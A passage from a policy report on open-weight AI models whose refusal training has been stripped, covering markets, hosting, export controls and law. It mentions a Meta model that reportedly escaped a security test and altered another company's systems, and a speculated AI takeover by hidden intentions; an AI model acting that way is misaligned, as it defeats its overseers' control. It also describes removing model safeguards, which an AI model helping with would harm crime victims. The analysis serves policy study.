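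That is the best evidence for the causal claim, but it is weaker than it looks. The downloads had accumulated since 2022 and include research, software tests and other lawful uses. The EleutherAI models date from 2021 and would be little help to a criminal today. The count also doesn't show whether these models lacked refusals because of secrecy.

Secrecy about refusal training mostly doesn't explain why the most popular models without it were released that way. EleutherAI released its models before refusal training was standard, so there was no established method to hide. Mistral AI released its first model in September 2023, after Anthropic and Meta had publicly described their safety training. It presented the chat version as a quick demonstration and said that this version had no moderation mechanisms. Zephyr, also among the most popular, had refusals removed from its training data because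 its developers found that the resulting model scored better and seemed more helpful.

Many smaller developers made the same choice. Lin and colleagues found 637 uncensored models whose publishers listed their training data. For 183 of them, someone had removed refusals and similar material from the data, and for the other 454, the data contained harmful content. These developers evidently didn't want refusals. The sample leaves out developers who didn't list their data, and nobody seems to have asked small developers why their models don't refuse.

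Money is a more plausible obstacle than secrecy. Basic refusals are cheap to teach, but calibrating them takes experts and testing. A small team might leave refusals out rather than release a model that refuses honest customers' requests. Better public guidance could help such a team, which is a reasonable argument for sharing methods, but there is no documented case of a developer giving up on refusals because it lacked a secret method.

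A model can also be well trained to refuse requests on one subject and hardly trained to refuse them on another. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the practical hacking tasks that government testers gave them. Published advice on distinguishing criminal hacking from security testing might improve such models, if their developers wanted them to refuse hacking requests. The developers may not want that, because their customers use the models partly for security work.

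Meanwhile, the supply has shifted towards stripped models. 10a Labs note that the main open-weight families now usually come with refusal training. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original stripped models a month. After a new tool automated most of the work, the rate rose to about 338. Some of the demand is commercial. Venice, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

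The Russian researchers who examined a leaked "hacker AI" service blame the publication of open-weight models for feeding demand for such services, Коммерсантъ reports. That is almost the opposite of the claim that keeping refusal training proprietary would feed the market. On this view, the market grows because companies share their weights, and it would grow whether or not they also shared their refusal methods.

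### Pirated software and the encryption controls of the 1990s

Pirated software resembles stripped models in several ways. A company builds a restriction into its product, one skilled person removes it, and others copy the result. The copies remain available even after a website hosting them shuts down. Most people get them free, while some pay for convenience or are tricked by a fake.

The methods of sharing can be the same too. In December 2026, PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers, described a members-only site where people share models through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Of the 33 models in the site's catalogue, 23 were stripped. Members earn extra credit for sharing a model that has only one available copy. But all the original pages were still public on Hugging Face, so members were making backups in case the models disappeared.

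The comparison fails on permission, because a person who downloads a model stripped of its refusal training usually isn't stealing anything. Software pirates copy a product against its owner's wishes, whereas the developer of an open-weight model invites people to copy it and often lets them change it. Some sellers do break the licence terms. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on 98 uncensored models, 25 of which had licences that didn't allow the commercial use.

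The harm also differs, because piracy mainly costs the software's owner sales, while a model stripped of its refusal training can be used against people who have nothing to do with its developer. Cheap legal streaming drew many listeners away from pirated music. Models that mistakenly refuse fewer requests could similarly win back novelists and security testers, but fraudsters would have no reason to switch.

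The encryption controls of the 1990s are a better comparison for attempts to keep powerful models scarce. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold their own strong encryption, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. A similar problem arose when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after a licence order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

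But a few programmers could write a good encryption program from published mathematics, on computers they already owned. Training a leading AI model takes so much money and specialised hardware that only a few companies can do it. Their decisions about whether to publish the weights, and what to leave out of the training data beforehand, matter far more than any one programmer's decision did in the 1990s.

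## Where can law and platforms act on harmful models?

Law and platforms can act on the companies that train, host or run models and on the people who use them for crime. They can do very little about a copy of the weights on somebody's own computer. Computer-crime law already covers most of what criminals do with AI, but few rules cover removing a model's refusals, posting the result and renting it out.

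### The developer before release

No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells officials to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

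The White House finished its detailed AI vetting framework in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption is for open-weight models made by US companies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says it seems to include Chinese models too.

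The framework's wording would settle the question, but the White House hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. A coalition from the left and right wants it published. Big companies got a preview that open-source developers largely missed, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, treats this as a benefit to those companies.

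Oddly, the exemption means that the government reviews models a company could still withdraw but not models that nobody can withdraw. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, which would therefore be exempt from review.

Reviewing an open-weight model can be useful even if someone later removes its safeguards. The order's test measures hacking ability, which largely survives when someone removes the refusals, so officials would learn roughly what criminals were about to get. MacCarthy responds to the common objection that removing safeguards makes review pointless by saying that safeguards on closed models can fail too, which is true but doesn't quite answer the objection.

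The European Union's AI Act has set binding rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Those who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against attack, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

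These duties would apply to a large Chinese model offered in Europe as well as an American one. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but a recall can't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

The Act hardly touches the people who strip models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing. If that money rented chips at $2 an hour, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it bought

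2,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations

That is about a thousandth of the threshold. The rule was meant to spare small companies that adapt a model for their own use, and it makes sense for that purpose. But the threshold is based on effort, and removing refusals takes so little that the rule doesn't cover it.

China regulates refusals more directly than either. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, many of which must pass a security assessment before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard for these services, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those that it ought to answer, so the standard penalises overrefusal as well as harmful answers.

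However, political content comes first on the standard's list of risks, and the rules cover services inside China but not copies run abroad. This may help explain why a Chinese model can be well trained to avoid censored subjects and still refuse none of a foreign tester's hacking tasks. Z.ai itself announced the two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and no published rule required it.

Beijing could do much more if it chose to. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so their government is best placed to stop a dangerous release before it happens. In July it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

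### The site that hosts the weights

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean that someone designed it for those purposes. A model with its safeguards removed can therefore stay on the site unless its publisher reveals a banned purpose.

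In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same publisher's other stripped version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other publishers' models that were openly marketed for attacks also stayed up, including one whose creators claim it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the rest.

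A rule based on a model's purpose is easy to evade, because a publisher can upload the same weights under a more neutral name. It is also hard to apply fairly. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, says the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face had an easier decision in May, when a fake OpenAI model on the site infected users' computers with software that steals passwords and other data. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports over 240,000 downloads before the site removed it. The decision was easy because the file harmed the people who downloaded it, whereas a model stripped of refusals causes harm only when someone misuses it.

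The law gives hosts little reason to be stricter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to provide a way to report illegal content, and they can become liable if they knowingly leave it up. But a text model without refusals is probably not illegal content in itself, so reporting one wouldn't oblige the host to act. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, though it is unclear how far that protection extends to model weights.

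Hugging Face could still do more under its own policy. Three accounts had published about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so consistent enforcement against a few publishers would remove a large share of what beginners can easily find. The site could also make users identify themselves before downloading the most capable stripped models. Both measures would inconvenience amateurs more than professionals, who can remove the refusals themselves or find a copy elsewhere. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, and Stokel-Walker thinks this makes how the site enforces its policy more important.

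### The company that runs the model

An inference provider has more control than a host because it can monitor what a model does and stop serving it. But US federal law doesn't require providers to keep a model's refusals in place or to ask customers how they plan to use the model, so Abliteration can sell its service openly.

Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues from the opposite political side, calling on the government to drop export controls on AI, but it would also rely on the firms that provide access to models. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* argues more generally that each rule should apply to whoever controls a particular decision.

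Checks like these would work better on companies that sell a model's answers than on cloud companies that rent out bare machines. A company that sells answers can read the requests and knows which model it is running. A cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it can't easily tell whether they are running a stripped model or training a weather model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but two years later it still hadn't adopted the rule.

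The Trump administration has considered a blunter measure, an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, reported this in the summer, after Moonshot published Kimi K3. Such an order would cut off services like Abliteration's, which run on GLM and DeepSeek, along with businesses that use the same models for lawful work. It would not cover American or French models whose safeguards had been removed. To target misuse, an order would have to base liability on whether a provider had kept any safeguards, regardless of where the model came from.

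### What export controls can still reach

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. They are poorly suited to restricting open weights because they generally exclude anything already published. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it excluded any model whose weights had been "published", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The department never enforced the wider rule that contained this control, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

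Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A downloaded file clearly isn't one, but the machinery and companies around it are still within reach, and the American government has tried or considered controls at several such points.

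One place to act is access to a model that a company runs on its own servers. The June licence order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted this access, and Khawam recalls that Anthropic shut out everybody because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. The order's legal basis is doubtful. Export rules assume that something moves from one country to another, but Tech Policy Press points out that the weights of hosted American models never leave the country. US law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether letting someone use a model counts as "releasing" it. Recent regulations suggest that it doesn't. Access controls can cover closed models and hosted copies of open ones, but not a model that someone runs at home.

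Computing power is easier to regulate because chips are physical goods. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to stop these companies from training advanced models on American chips. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk of diversion.

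The rule could slow the development of the next Kimi or GLM, and so delay the stripped versions that would follow, but it doesn't affect current models. The checks concern who owns the customer, so a criminal from another country who rents a few chips to run a stripped model would pass them.

The government could also act against a developer directly. It has considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence to supply the company, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has said that sanctions are possible. Either step might hurt Moonshot's business and discourage others from publishing models, but it would not remove existing copies of Kimi.

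Critics doubt that the benefits of controlling open models would outweigh the drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check every customer's identity, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether blocking one supplier controls a capability or only affects who can get it easily. The answer seems to depend on timing. Chip controls can delay a capability that nobody has published yet, but once it is published, access controls mainly affect how much effort some people need to get it.

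### Sellers

Stolen accounts are the easiest product to prosecute because breaking into an account was a crime long before chatbots existed. The June executive order created no new offence, but it directed the attorney general to prioritize three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer break-ins and wire fraud, when someone uses AI to get into a computer illegally.

Victims can also sue. In December 2024 Microsoft brought a case in a federal court in Virginia against people it accused of using customers' stolen credentials to enter its AI service. According to Microsoft, they resold the access with software for getting around its safeguards, and buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. A court order let the company seize a website central to the operation. Two months later Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.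 The court acted quickly against the website, but it may be hard to bring sellers who live abroad to court.

xAI could sue Kriminal for reselling Grok, but breaking a contract isn't a crime in itself. Prosecutors would have to show that the seller meant to help customers commit crimes.

Renting out an open-weight model stripped of its refusal training is harder still to punish, since security testers and novelists can use the same service lawfully. British law comes closest to covering it. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing it is likely to help someone commit a hacking offence, and the Fraud Act has a similar rule for tools used in fraud. Advertising ransomware on a criminal forum gives prosecutors much of their evidence, so a seller who instead used a bland website with terms forbidding misuse would be much harder to convict.

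Sellers of fakes commit fraud against their own customers. Those customers are unlikely to call the police.

### Users

Hacking, fraud and extortion are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, so prosecutors rarely need a special law on AI. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used chatbots to help him write a computer virus. He received a suspended prison sentence.

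People who run a model at home with its refusal training stripped out are hard to find. Investigators have to start from the victim's computer or the stolen money, as they would in any other case.

A government can also make attacks less rewarding, and this works whatever model the attacker has. The June order directed officials to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also called for them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including leading AI models where appropriate. Many of these organisations were among those that gained least from the head start that Mythos Preview gave selected defenders.

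### Tools that make sexual images

The law goes further on sexual images than on anything else in this market. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The act covers publishing images, so someone can still legally post a model that makes them.

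Local officials have used older laws against the services themselves. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudifying" websites under California's law on unfair business practices. By the following summer about ten of them had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, though in the United States it is not entirely clear whether that includes images of children who don't exist. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed, on constitutional grounds, a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-made images of that kind at home. The government appealed the dismissal, and charges that he had produced such images and sent them to a minor went ahead.

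Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to possess, create or distribute an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Ministers later promised to ban nudifying tools as well. In the EU, the Council and the European Parliament both backed adding AI tools of this kind to the AI Act's list of banned practices.

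A law against possessing AI tools adapted to make abuse images of children reaches further along the supply chain than any rule on hacking models. It makes the file itself illegal, so a host must remove it and anyone who keeps a private copy commits a crime. Legislators could do this because such tools have no lawful users to protect. They couldn't easily do the same for hacking models, which the police's own security contractors may need. The law also doesn't cover general-purpose image models, even if a user can get them to produce the same pictures.

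With closed models, regulators have a company to deal with. British and EU regulators opened investigations in January 2026 into sexual images that people made with Grok.

### The dispute over open weights

Few people in this debate say they want to ban open-weight models outright. In July 2026, while the administration was considering action against Moonshot, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations published a letter against broad restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate its break-in, an example that supporters of open models could also cite. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026).

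Anthropic didn't sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Amodei wants controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

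How much Amodei's principle would restrict depends on which capabilities count as dangerous. A month later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched the withheld Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. If that level of capability counts as dangerous, the principle would rule out the strongest open models now available but allow hundreds of weaker ones. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to those who run open ones.

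Hadley supports open models but wants developers to try removing a model's refusals before they release it. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is very capable, Hadley thinks the right response may be a limited release or none. Every published defence has done so poorly that refusals would be easy to remove from nearly all models, so the decision would depend on how capable the model was, much as it would under Amodei's proposal.

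MacCarthy's proposal goes furthest, with compulsory reviews and a ban on models that fail them. A US ban could reach Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. MacCarthy compares it to laws against guns and pirated films, which do some good even though criminals break them, but admits that offshore servers are a gap and hopes to close it through cooperation with China. The ban would push dangerous models underground, where MacCarthy expects ordinary companies to find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web.

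That is probably right about ordinary companies, but if a hosting ban removed the free public copies, criminal sellers could start charging for the models themselves. The ban would then create the kind of black market that secrecy about refusal training hasn't created, though perhaps with far fewer customers than Hugging Face has downloads today.

The proposals would affect different products:

| Proposal | What it would touch | What it would miss |
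|---|---|---|
| No broad restrictions (July letter, Business Software Alliance) | Nothing directly | Everything that existing criminal law misses |
| Tests of powerful models, open or closed (Amodei) | Future stripped models and services built on them | Models already published, stolen accounts |
| Removal tests before release (Hadley) | The same, if developers act on the results | The same |
| Ban on models that fail a review (MacCarthy) | Free stripped models on American sites, services on American servers | Private copies, offshore servers, stolen accounts |
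| Checks by inference providers (Hadley) | Rented stripped models such as Luciferus, if the provider complies | Models that run at home, fakes |
| Chip controls (Amodei) | Future Chinese open-weight models | Everything on sale now |

None of these measures would do much about stolen accounts, which depend on ordinary theft, or about disguised models that never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

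Any American scheme that required a license to publish model weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000, in a case about the encryption controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are different because nobody can read a trillion numbers to learn how a model works, as programmers can with source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

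Scott Alexander makes a case for waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but argues that politicians dislike paying to prevent disasters and react strongly once one has begun. Campaigning for early action is therefore worth the effort only if the first visible harm would come too late for governments to respond. Alexander thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not of crime, where governments would step in after hackers had done some billions of dollars of damage. Even with biological weapons, Alexander expects AI to double the harm an attacker could do before it increases that harm a thousandfold, and expects a ban after the first few deaths.

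The main weakness in this argument, as Alexander notes, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one during the short period when AI helps only a little. The first warning could then be a catastrophe. He considers this less likely, partly because he expects hacking to alarm people first.

A second weakness is that a late ban works especially badly on open weights. By the time a model causes the first serious harm, it will already be on thousands of computers, along with copies stripped of their refusal training, and the ban could only stop its successors. That may be acceptable for hacking, because software makers can patch the flaws an old model finds, and defenders will have newer models. It is much less acceptable for biology, where a recipe that works today will still work in ten years.
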